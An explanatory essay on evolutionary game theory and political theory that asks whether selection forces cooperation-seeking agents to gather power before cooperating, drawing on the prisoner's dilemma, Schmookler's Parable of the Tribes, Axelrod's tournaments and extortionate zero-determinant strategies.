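# Does selection force cooperative agents to seek power first?

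## Repeated games, reproduction and what counts as power

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games against one another and reproduce according to their scores. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, and economists, sociologists and philosophers have since adopted it. One of its central problems is cooperation, meaning a move that lowers the player's own score but raises the other player's score by more. If the highest scorers leave the most copies of themselves, cooperators would seem likely to die out.

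Suppose an agent wants mutual cooperation as an end in itself (a cooperation-seeking agent) and lives where the winners of contests multiply and the losers vanish. It may conclude that it has to gather power before it can cooperate, because otherwise agents that did gather power will replace it. A power-first policy puts power ahead of cooperation now so that the agent can cooperate from a position of strength later. Whether selection pushes an agent into this policy depends on how the games work, how scores determine the number of copies each agent leaves, and what "power" means, since an agent can have power in one sense but not in another.

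### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the standard model of the problem at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners that gave it its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Without the story, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (withhold the benefit), and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The usual points are these, with A's score first:

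| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores higher by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any game whose payoffs have the same ranking is a prisoner's dilemma. Most theorists also require that two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player more (6 points here) than taking turns exploiting each other (5 points).

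The donation game is a simpler version with only two parameters, b and c. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) defines a cooperator as a player who gives up c points to give the other player b points, with b larger than c, and a defector as one who gives up and gives nothing. Two cooperators get b − c each, two defectors get 0, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −c and the defector b. With b = 3 and c = 1, and one point added to every score, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, nearly those of the table. Defecting in the donation game always saves c points, while in the table it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

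### From scores to copies

If a large population is half cooperators and half defectors, and everyone plays one round with a random partner, each player meets a cooperator half the time. Cooperators then average 1.5 points, defectors average 3, and the whole population averages 2.25. Under the copying rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each type reproduces in proportion to its average score, so its new share is its current share multiplied by that score and divided by the population's average. The cooperators' share falls to 1/2 × 1.5/2.25, or one third. In the next generation, cooperators average 1 point and defectors average 7/3, so the cooperators' share falls to 3/17, about 18 percent. After one more generation, it is about 6 percent.

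Over the same steps, the population's average score falls from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50 and continues toward 1. Selection favors the type that scores higher than its neighbors, and the spread of that type lowers everyone's score.

In the calculation above, the game is the only source of fitness, the expected rate at which a type gets copied. Cooperators decline more slowly if fitness also comes from elsewhere. If everyone starts with 10 extra points, the first step takes cooperators from 50 percent to 47 percent instead of 33 percent. They still decline because, when cooperators make up a share x of the population, defectors have 1 + x more points of fitness than they do, which is positive for every x.

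Shrinking the steps until change is continuous gives the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here x_i is the share of type i, π_i is its average score, and π̄ is the average score of the whole population. The left side is how fast the share of type i changes. A type spreads when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below, and the change is faster when the gap is wider. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret the equation in two ways, neither of which requires rational players. Either genes carry the strategies and successful types have more offspring, or people imitate those who do better than they do.

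The equation cannot produce a type that is missing, so a population of only cooperators stays that way, but even a few defectors will take over if they are present. More generally, Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that if every strategy starts with some share of the population, any strategy that does worse than the same alternative against every opponent disappears in the limit.

### What repetition changes

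All of that holds for strangers who meet once. When the same two players meet repeatedly, as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so a player who defects in one round may be worse off in later ones.

Whether players cooperate depends partly on whether they know when the game ends. If they know which round is last, both defect in it, because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, a tutorial for a game theory software library, applies the replicator equation to all 32 strategies for a two-round game. The population ends up averaging 1 point a round, the score for mutual defection. Theorists therefore usually leave the end open and set a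 continuation probability, the chance after each round that the same two players meet again.

Two strategies recur below. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move; it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then score an average of 30 points each, and two always-defectors 10 each. When always-defect plays tit-for-tat, it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14, and tit-for-tat averages 9.

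Start again from a half-and-half population and apply the same copying rule. Tit-for-tat averages 19.5 points and always-defect 12, and tit-for-tat's share rises from 50 percent to 62 in one step. It does so although it loses every match against always-defect. (In fact tit-for-tat can never finish ahead of the player it faces.)

A population of tit-for-tat players can keep always-defect out only if the probability of another round is above one half. Even when that probability is 0.9, tit-for-tat dies out if it starts with less than 1/17 of the population, because its players meet each other too rarely.

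### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, where chance averages out. The usual model for a finite population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, produces an identical copy, and an individual chosen uniformly at random dies, so the population size N stays constant. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves that the process approaches the replicator equation when the population is large and selection is weak.

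In a population of N individuals, a single mutant that is exactly as fit as the rest has a 1/N chance of taking over, because each individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of the entire population. Selection favors a mutant whose chance is above 1/N and opposes one whose chance is below it.

When one defector plays one-shot games among 99 cooperators and score alone sets fitness, the defector averages 5 points and the cooperators about 2.97. The defector then has a 5 in 299 chance, or 1.7 percent, of being the next to reproduce, and a 1 percent chance of being the next to disappear. Applied to every later step, the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive gives the defector a 41 percent chance of taking over, about forty times the 1 percent chance it would have if score didn't affect fitness. The defector is still more likely than not to die out, even though defection is the better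 move in every possible state of the population.

Luck can also help cooperation. When the continuation probability is 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among 99 always-defectors scores 9 points at first, while the defectors score about 10. Under the replicator equation, a type that rare would die out. In the Moran process, it can reach eight copies by luck and then outscore the defectors. Its chance of taking over is about 4 percent, four times that of a neutral mutant.

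Population size and mutation rate can together determine whether players come to cooperate. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated infinitely repeated games among players who remember the last round or two and imitate one another. With 100 players and rare mutations, most donation games stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of one in a hundred, the populations reached full cooperation. Mutation supplies the reciprocators that break up a population of defectors. In a large population, the resulting variety also slows the spread of unconditional cooperators, who allow defectors to return.

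### Three meanings of power

A player can score higher than its rival, as always-defect does when it beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9. This is an advantage in relative payoff, which some people would call power.

Power can also mean control over what the other player gets, which psychologists call fate control. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) measures it by how far one player's choice moves the other's average outcome. In the table above, B averages 4 points if A cooperates and 0.5 if A defects, so A's fate control over B is 3.5 points. B has the same fate control over A. In the donation game, each player's fate control is b. By this measure, the players in a prisoner's dilemma have equal power, however unequal their scores become.

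*A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) includes some broader definitions of power. In one, from the economist Pranab Bardhan, A has power over B if A can alter the game itself so that B's equilibrium outcome changes. An agent following a power-first policy seeks control over both what others receive and the terms of later contests.

Power can also mean a stock of resources, such as money, territory or weapons, that carries over from one contest to the next. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* cites a similar common definition, asymmetric control over valued resources.

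All of these differ in one unusual match. In the endlessly repeated game, a player can use a strategy that LaPorte and colleagues call an equalizer, which holds the opponent's average score at a chosen level whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs above, one such strategy cooperates two times in three after the opponent has cooperated, never after cooperating while the opponent defected, and one time in three after both have defected. Against it, an opponent who always cooperates and one who always defects both average exactly 2 points a round.

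Against an opponent that always defects, the equalizer has complete control over its opponent's income but loses badly, averaging 0.75 points a round. If the defector also had a million points from earlier matches, it would have both the lead and the stock, but it still could not raise its own average above 2, because the rules give it no way to spend those points. Control can be mutual, unlike a lead, since the defector could raise the equalizer's average from 0.75 to 3.67 by always cooperating.

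Outside such puzzles, a group that has power in one sense often has it in another. Wildschut and Insko describe an experiment in which four-person groups folded paper figures for money. One group had the right to confiscate what the others made, which gave it control, and it also ended up the richest.

In the basic models, however, a successful type gains only more copies of itself. Each copy faces the same payoff table as everyone else and has no more control over other players than its parent had. Anyone arguing that power must come first therefore has to add a way for players to turn winnings into control over others.

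### Selection and incentive

Cooperation can become rarer through selection or through incentives. Selection reduces cooperation when cooperators leave fewer copies and defectors replace them, even if no agent understands why. Cooperators can also respond to incentives by anticipating the outcome and changing their strategy.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) uses selection to explain business behavior. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck, so an economist can predict which practices will spread without assuming that any manager is trying to maximize anything. An agent therefore need not want the outcome it was selected for. The forum post *Optimisation* gives a human example. Evolution favored drives that led to offspring, but people with those drives use contraceptives.

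Selection eliminates a cooperation-seeking agent, along with its wish for cooperation. Under incentive, the agent survives but behaves like its rivals, and it might go back to cooperating if the payoffs changed. Under imitation, the agent survives but its strategy does not, and whether its aims survive depends on how much it copied. Neither selection nor incentive settles what the agent ought to do.

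Showing that power-seekers have better odds does not show that selection forces agents to seek power. A lone defector with every advantage still failed 59 times in 100. Selection would force power-seeking only if cooperation-seeking agents that skip gathering power had almost no chance of lasting, either because others replace them or because they foresee being replaced and start seeking power themselves.

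A power-first agent holds back cooperation until it has control, and it must still want to cooperate then. An agent that cooperates from the start and gains power from the payoffs, as tit-for-tat does with its 30 points a match, has not put power first. The question is whether, under selection, an agent that wants to cooperate must wait until it has control before cooperating, or else be replaced by agents that sought power from the start.

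## The argument that rivals must match power with power

One argument that cooperators have little choice comes from *The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler, 1984), which imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose it, but one tribe sets out to conquer its neighbors and is strong enough to do so. Schmookler finds four possible outcomes for the others.

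Schmookler concludes that the "ways of power" spread whatever happens to a tribe facing a conqueror. The conqueror may wipe out the tribe and take its land, or subdue the tribe and remake it for the conqueror's own use. If the tribe flees, the empire expands into the territory it left. To defend itself successfully, the tribe has to become more like its attacker. By "ways of power" Schmookler means anything that helps a society prevail over others, including its weapons, chain of command, economy and people's beliefs. He defines power as the capacity to get one's way against someone else's will, which comes close to control over what others receive.

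Schmookler, an American writer, offers this as a theory of the last ten thousand years. Hunter-gatherer bands were small and much alike because they depended on whatever food nature supplied. Farming removed that limit, and populations grew until societies ran into each other, with no authority above them to decide who got the land. A society that stopped at its neighbor's border had to accept that scarcity would kill some of its own people, and some societies were sure to take their neighbors' land rather than accept this. Farming also let societies differ far more than bands had, which gave selection more variation to act on.

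The parable needs only one conqueror, and with many tribes, at least one is likely. If 20 tribes each have a 95 percent chance of being peaceful, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are is about 36 percent. Even if each tribe has only a 1 percent chance per generation of turning to conquest, the chance that none of the 20 does so within ten generations is about 13 percent. But a conqueror also needs strength, and Schmookler makes his aggressor "potent" as well as ambitious. An aggressor no stronger than its neighbors might lose its first war.

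### Destruction, absorption and imitation

Conquerors are most likely to destroy a people when they are far stronger and want the land but not its inhabitants. One of Schmookler's examples comes from Thucydides. After the island of Melos resisted Athens and then surrendered, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to live there. This is selection in its plainest form, since one society replaced another.

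The effects of absorption vary more. The Incas and later the Spanish left much of village life in Peru as it was and collected tribute. In the hills of Ceylon, the British replaced forest and scattered Sinhalese villages with English-owned estates and Tamil laborers from India within about a century. Schmookler thinks the gap between the two societies explains most of the difference. If conqueror and conquered have similar economies, the new rulers can take their share and change little, whereas a conqueror with a far more productive system gains by installing it. Rome, for example, changed Gaul and Spain more than the Middle East, which was already comparably organized. A conquered society that stays the same also stays weak, so someone else can conquer it later.

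A tribe that defends itself keeps its independence but has to change how it lives. Japan industrialized after watching the European powers divide up the rest of Asia. Schmookler quotes C. N. Parkinson as saying that France became a national state out of fear of England, Germany out of fear of France, and Italy out of fear of Austria.

Schmookler counts imitation as a defeat too, because the tribe did not freely choose its new way of life. For a cooperation-seeking agent, though, it is very different from destruction. No Melian community remained to pursue the Melians' aims, while the Japanese could still decide what to do with their new strength. A threatened tribe has to copy whatever makes the aggressor strong, such as iron weapons, horses or central command. It doesn't have to copy the wish to conquer. If every peaceful tribe armed itself and none attacked, the ways of power would have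 spread everywhere and conquest would have stopped. (Japan, as it happens, went on to build an empire of its own.)

### Selection without ambition

When coal dust blackened parts of Britain, a species of pale moth grew darker over the generations because predators easily spotted the pale ones. Schmookler uses this example to explain the limits of his claim. Color helped decide which moths survived, but it did not determine how they flew or what they ate. Selection for power could likewise shape civilization even if most people cared mainly about other things. People must be capable of aggression for this to happen, but they need not be inclined to it. In an article also titled *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (2013) still locates the cause in the overall system of societies, not in human nature or human choice.

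Selection of this kind can be slow, since weak societies may survive beside strong ones for centuries before anyone attacks them. Unlike moths, people can see the danger coming. Schmookler remarks that a moth with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken itself. Societies therefore have an incentive to seek power, in addition to being selected for it, and either the incentive or the selection could produce the same arms race.

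The historical evidence is weaker than the parable's logic might suggest. Schmookler grants that a long trend toward more powerful societies does not prove that selection for power caused it, since many of the same changes also give people things they want, as when iron is used for plows as well as swords. He also leaves open how much modern industry spread through compulsion and how much through choice.

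Schmookler discusses at length an apparent counterexample, the Mongol conquests of China, in which nomads beat a larger and more sophisticated civilization and then took up Chinese ways. He replies that no settled army could match the nomads' mounted archers, and that the nomads attacked when China was corrupt and divided. On their adoption of Chinese ways, he points out that winning a war is different from controlling the peace, and that the Mongols had no practical way to turn China's farmers into herders. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the theory somewhat. If winners can end up copying losers, we cannot predict whose way of life will spread just from knowing who won.

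### Six premises and three conclusions

The parable combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Put generally, so that it covers firms or players in a repeated game as well as tribes, the argument has six premises:

1. Competitors differ, and others copy the successful ones or the unsuccessful ones disappear.
2. Success means beating rivals, so doing well is not enough.
3. Power won now makes later wins likelier.
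4. Gaining power costs cooperation.
5. An agent's good aims survive the gaining of power.
6. Nobody can leave the contest, and nobody enforces rules that would protect the competitors.

One might conclude from some or all of these premises that power-seekers replace cooperators, that cooperators come to behave like power-seekers, or that cooperators ought to seek power first. The three conclusions do not rest on the same premises.

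| Premise | Power-seekers replace cooperators | Cooperators behave like power-seekers | Cooperators ought to seek power first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The successful spread | needed | not needed | not needed |
| 2. Success means beating rivals | needed | needed | needed |
| 3. Power carries over | needed | needed | needed |
| 4. Power costs cooperation | needed | needed | needed |
| 5. Good aims survive | not needed | not needed | needed |
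| 6. No exit and no enforced rules | needed | needed | needed |

Premise 2 matters because an agent can do well without ever beating a rival, as tit-for-tat does. If conquest worked the same way, peaceful tribes that traded with each other could outgrow a conqueror that beat each of them one on one.

Without premise 3, defectors might still replace cooperators, as they do in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but power would not be the cause. A conqueror would start each war on equal terms, however many it had already won, and a peaceful tribe would gain nothing by storing up strength. In the parable, power carries over because the empire absorbs the territory of those it defeats.

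The claim that agents must seek power first depends on premise 4. An agent that can gain power by cooperating has no reason to delay cooperation. Schmookler himself gives cases where power and generosity went together. Machiavelli thought Florence would have ruled all Tuscany if it had allied with its neighbors or helped them instead of bullying them, and he noted that Rome extended its rule partly by accepting invitations to settle other people's disputes. Neither city sought cooperation for its own sake, but if giving others something they value is sometimes the easiest way to rule them, premise 4 doesn't hold in every case.

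If premise 6 is false, a cooperator may be able to leave or rely on someone else to restrain its rivals. Premise 1 isn't needed to explain why agents behave like power-seekers or to decide whether they should. A tribe has reason to arm even if nobody ever copies conquerors, but only if it foresees an attack or at least fears one. Copying makes the danger keep returning, because defeating one conqueror leaves others who have learned its methods.

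Premise 5 matters only for the advice. An empire replaces its neighbors whether its rulers are kind or cruel, and a frightened tribe builds walls whatever it plans to do later. But a power-first policy makes sense for a cooperation-seeking agent only if it still wants to cooperate once it is strong. Even together, the six premises do not prove that the agent ought to follow the policy, because that also depends on whether the later cooperation is worth the cooperation withheld and the harm done along the way.

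Schmookler offers little support for premise 5. He expects a long struggle to favor societies that want more power than they materially need, and he suspects that the struggle also selects against moral scruples. If he is right, the reasons for expecting power-seekers to win are also reasons to distrust a cooperator's promise to cooperate after winning.

### Hobbes, Waltz and more recent versions

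Thomas Hobbes made a related argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Someone who plants crops or builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take it. The invaders then face the same danger from others. Hobbes thought the reasonable response was anticipation, which means mastering as many other people as possible before they become a threat. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, those who would be content with less cannot survive for long by defense alone. Hobbes's argument doesn't depend on people copying winners, because fear is enough to make peaceful people behave like conquerors. Schmookler accepts much of this, but he thinks the struggle began with farming and that Hobbes was wrong to call it the state of nature.

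Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, applied similar reasoning to states, which have no government above them. Fiammenghi defends him against the common objection that he assumed all states are selfish, pointing out that Waltz's states can have any mixture of characters. Whatever its own character, a state is constrained by the others unless they are all pacifists. The system stays competitive unless all or almost all states become permanently peaceful. This is close to the parable, but Waltz's states mainly want security, and they tend to combine against a state that grows too strong, so seeking as much power as possible can backfire. John Mearsheimer goes further, arguing that because no state can be sure what another intends, the safest course for a great power is to become the strongest.

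In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt disputed the claim that anarchy makes states seek power. He argued that the absence of a central authority allows states to rely on force but does not make them do so, and that states that deal with each other peacefully can come to see their interests differently. In a later reply to Mearsheimer, he argued that the basic structures of international politics are social and not strictly material. But Wendt allowed that a predatory state, if one emerged, would force the others to respond. Schmookler's parable starts from that case, so Wendt's objection mostly concerns how often predators arise and whether states must treat every neighbor as one.

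Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the idea far beyond war. In Alexander's general pattern, competitors discover that they can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper and the rest disappear, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead any more. In one of his examples, a sect of rats on an overcrowded island gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. No rat controls another, so the example does not depend on premise 3.

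In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. The first is a race that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, so everyone has a reason to make a deal. The second is a contest in which agents with good values are at a disadvantage and their rivals are content with the result. The parable contains both. The conquering tribe benefits from its conquests and has no reason to sign a treaty, at least while it is winning. But when the surviving tribes arm against each other, they may all prefer smaller arsenals, and an enforceable treaty would help them all.

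In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Kristian Rönn calls selection pressures "Darwinian demons" when they reward short-sighted behavior that does widespread harm. They can arise wherever there is variation, selection and retention of what survived, and his examples include cancer, overfishing and corporate fraud. Many of these do not depend on power either. A boat that exceeds its quota catches more fish without gaining control over the other boats. Rönn comes closest to Schmookler when he describes arms races for resources and weapons. He argues that at some point a state can't choose to drop out, citing the Los Alamos scientists, who believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb.

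### The anarchists' reply

*Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* (Australopithecus, Schmookler and Manes, 1985) is an exchange about the argument in a radical environmentalist journal. "Australopithecus" was the pen name of the journal's editor, John Davis. He praised Schmookler's book in a review but later asked him about anarchists who wanted to replace the state with small self-governing communities. Schmookler answered in 1986 that people had lived that way until about 10,000 years ago, and that conquest and tyranny had followed. He saw the state as a symptom of the failure to control power.

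Part of the quarrel was about what "anarchy" means. Schmookler calls a system anarchic to the extent that it can't prevent unjust violence that people could reasonably have anticipated, and he accepts that Nazi Germany counts as anarchic under this definition. Christoph Manes, an environmentalist who defended anarchism, called the usage idiosyncratic and confusing. His objection has some merit, because if tyranny is a kind of anarchy, the claim that anarchy lets the strong dominate the weak is nearly true by definition.

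Manes nevertheless agreed that when one community begins to centralize power, the others seem to have to do the same, perish or flee. But he asked what would happen if the neighbors already knew the parable. They could attack the would-be conqueror early and together, and other communities would feel obliged to help. They would not copy the conqueror's organization, because they would regard that as suicide. Manes thought Schmookler had treated a historical pattern as a law.

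Schmookler replied that something like this pattern had occurred about half a dozen times, in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, India, Mesoamerica and coastal Peru. Each time, struggles among small communities ended in large centralized states. This is better evidence than a single case, but it does not quite answer Manes, because his communities, unlike these, know how such struggles tend to end.

His stronger reply was that the neighbors might not come. Manes proposed what is known in international affairs as collective security, and because helping is voluntary, each ally may decide that the war is too far away to matter. Machiavelli had described Rome's more distant neighbors making this mistake until the war reached them. Even allies that know the danger may be tempted to let someone else fight. The members of the League of Nations had promised to resist aggression, but they did not stop Mussolini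 when he invaded Abyssinia in 1935.

Schmookler preferred a central authority with limited powers for small communities. A world tyranny would leave nobody outside it, so for the whole world he thought the best solution might be collective security with a small peacekeeping force. He thought this could work only if the strongest possible aggressor were very weak compared with the combined response. Manes objected that any authority able to keep the peace would need roads, weapons, factories and trained officials, and would therefore rebuild the industrial power Manes wanted to dismantle. By then Manes had conceded the point about war for the sake of argument and was mainly defending wilderness.

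Neither man advised peaceful tribes to seize power before a conqueror did. Schmookler proposed making premise 6 false by creating enforceable rules. He wrote that people are neither all devils nor all saints, so any workable order has to contain the few who would abuse power.

### How far a tribe can run

Premise 6 also requires that nobody can leave. Schmookler thinks fleeing only delays the confrontation. Hunter-gatherers survived longest in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, some because they had retreated there and others because nobody had reached them yet. Better transport later let outsiders reach remote places, and new ways of using resources gave them reasons to want the land. Britain reached Australia, and when Schmookler was writing, Brazil was pushing into the Amazon. Large farming societies can't easily move, although distance protected the civilizations of Asia until Europe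 became powerful enough to reach them.

How long a refuge stays safe depends on how fast the conqueror's reach grows. If that reach grows by 1 percent a year, a refuge ten times as far away as the conqueror can reach today stays safe for about 230 years. Doubling the distance adds only about 70 years. If growth stalls, or the conqueror never wants the land, the refuge can last indefinitely.

The Icelandic commonwealth lasted a little over three centuries, from about 930 until Icelanders accepted the Norwegian king's rule in the 1260s. Manes puts it at five centuries and credits Iceland with holding off feudal Europe without a king or a standing army, but its isolation in the North Atlantic surely helped. Still, for about ten generations Icelanders were neither conquered nor forced to build a state like their neighbors', which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a society must seek power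 at once or disappear.

A tribe that flees also gives up its land, and the conqueror may grow stronger by taking it. The tribe can cooperate with whoever came along, but it can do little for those who stayed behind. Alexander also considers a society that stays put behind a wall, literal or otherwise, and shuts out foreign armies, goods and ideas. As outsiders grow stronger, this society has to devote more of its resources to the wall. Its people may keep their aims, but they still have to match their rivals' power.

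## Whether selection rewards beating an opponent or scoring well

A society behind a wall has to keep pace with its rivals, because a defense that loses is worth little however well its people live. Players in a repeated game may not have to. Tit-for-tat loses a ten-round match against always-defect by 9 points to 14, yet it can still spread, which counts against premise 2, that success means beating rivals.

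Selection compares players' average scores across all their matches, and a player can have a high average without ever outscoring an opponent. Against a defector, tit-for-tat scores 9 points, one fewer than the 10 a defector would score. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 30, which is 16 more than the 14 a defector would score. One match with another tit-for-tat player therefore offsets the loss from 16 matches with defectors, so tit-for-tat spreads once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population.

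Longer matches lower the share of tit-for-tat players needed for the strategy to spread. Over exactly 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 600 points each, while a defector gets only 204 against a tit-for-tat player. Against a defector, tit-for-tat still scores just one point less than another defector would, so it spreads once it makes up more than 1/397 of the population.

Reciprocators can start from an even smaller share if they tend to meet each other. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who ran the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, writes on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that he proved a small cluster of reciprocators can start cooperation among egoists. If matches last ten rounds, the cluster's members need to play only one in 21 of their matches against each other, however rare they are in the population.

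### Axelrod's tournaments

*Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) describes Axelrod's first tournament, which had fourteen entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the contest five times to reduce the effect of luck. He ranked the programs by points, not by matches won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and came first without winning a match.

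The 62 entrants in the second tournament knew all this and could design programs to exploit it. Tit-for-tat won again (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

Axelrod then simulated natural selection among all the entries from the second tournament. Each program's share of the next generation depended on its current share and its score, much as in the copying rule described earlier. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a program called Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that would defect first. Harrington grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, it had fewer programs to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Tit-for-tat stayed in the lead throughout.

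These results depend on which other strategies enter. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and each average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

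In a much larger tournament, described in *A new preprint* (2025), tit-for-tat did not win, and the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th. Most of the programs that ranked above it were trained by reinforcement learning. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all of them. The winners still reciprocated and were "nice," which Axelrod defined as not defecting first. Axelrod had also advised players not to be envious, but the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the study describes the winners as "slightly envious." Paying a little attention to the opponent's score seems to help, but this doesn't mean a player has to outscore the opponent.

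### Fixing the relation between two scores

Until 2012 most game theorists assumed that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma couldn't force an unfair split on an opponent who was free to respond. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that it could. Acting alone, player A can enforce a relation of this form between the two average scores in an endless game:

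$$\alpha s_A + \beta s_B + \gamma = 0$$

A chooses the three constants, within limits, and the relation then holds whatever B does. In the equalizer described earlier, α is zero, so the relation contains only B's score, which A has therefore fixed. A can't fix its own score in the same way.

William Press found these strategies by accident. As he recounts in the magazine Inference (2021), he had written a program to search for the best strategies that remember one round, and it crashed every time in a thousand runs. The program assumed that a player who changed strategy would change its own score, which was false in some matches. Press sent the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked out the algebra within a day. A certain determinant (a number computed from a matrix) becomes zero if either player chooses the right probabilities, so they called these strategies "zero-determinant".

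An extortionate strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that gives A a fixed multiple of B's surplus, where "surplus" means points above the 1 point a round that both get from mutual defection. Suppose A wants three times B's surplus. After each round, A can take its own surplus, subtract three times B's, and use the result to decide how likely it is to change its move:

| Last round | A's surplus minus three times B's | Chance that A changes its move |
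|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 4/26 |
| Only B defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only A defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

A player who stops cooperating has to start again before it can stop a second time, so over a long game A switches in each direction equally often. The negative numbers determine how often A stops cooperating and the positive number determines how often it starts, so the middle column averages zero and A's surplus is three times B's. B can't change this ratio by remembering more rounds than A does.

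If B always cooperates, A defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and A averages 3.73 points per round while B averages 1.91. If B always defects, both average 1. Anything B does to raise its own score raises A's by three times as much, so a B that cares only about its own points should cooperate every time. Tit-for-tat is the same kind of strategy with a factor of 1, which forces equal scores.

Press and Dyson thought the outcome depended on whether B understands that A could change its strategy. A player that only adjusts its play to get more points will give in. A player that recognizes the extortion might refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that A will offer better terms. Refusing doesn't work if A has fixed its strategy and won't revise it. But B can also demand three times A's surplus, and then the only scores that satisfy both demands are 1 and 1.

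### People who faced an extortioner

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak describe an experiment that tested whether people give in to extortion. People played against either an extortionate program or a generous one, without knowing what kind of opponent they had. The extortionate program outscored every person it played, but the generous program averaged more points because people cooperated with it more. People facing the extortionate program could earn high pay or the same pay as their opponent, but not both, and many chose to defect. When the experimenters told participants that their opponent was a computer program, participants cooperated equally with both kinds.

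That experiment lasted 60 rounds. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, thought people might need more rounds to learn which choices scored well, so they ran 500 rounds with 64 students and told them all that the opponent was a computer. This time the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points a round that constant mutual cooperation would have earned.

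Students facing the extortioner gradually gave in, cooperating in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. But they averaged only 1.70 points, while students who faced the generous program averaged 2.75.

Xu and colleagues changed both the length of the game and what people knew, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each change mattered. People may accept treatment from a machine that they would resent from a person, and a student who knows that the program's strategy is fixed has no reason to hold out for better terms. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an extortioner with a fixed strategy can score well while beating an opponent who learns.

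### Extortioners in a population

Extortioners never played each other in these experiments, but they will when successful players multiply. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) analyzed this situation in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, using the donation game. Mutual defection in that game gives each player 0, and two extortioners who play each other also get 0.

When cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, an extortioner that demands three times the other's score gets 2.4 points a round from an unconditional cooperator, who gets 0.8. Two unconditional cooperators get 2 each. Extortioners do better than cooperators while they are rare, but they stop spreading once they make up a third of the population, because the two types do equally well at that point. Other strategies can then invade the mixture, including win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates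 only if both players made the same move in the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift players always score higher on average than these extortioners in a population made up of only the two types, if it has more than four members.

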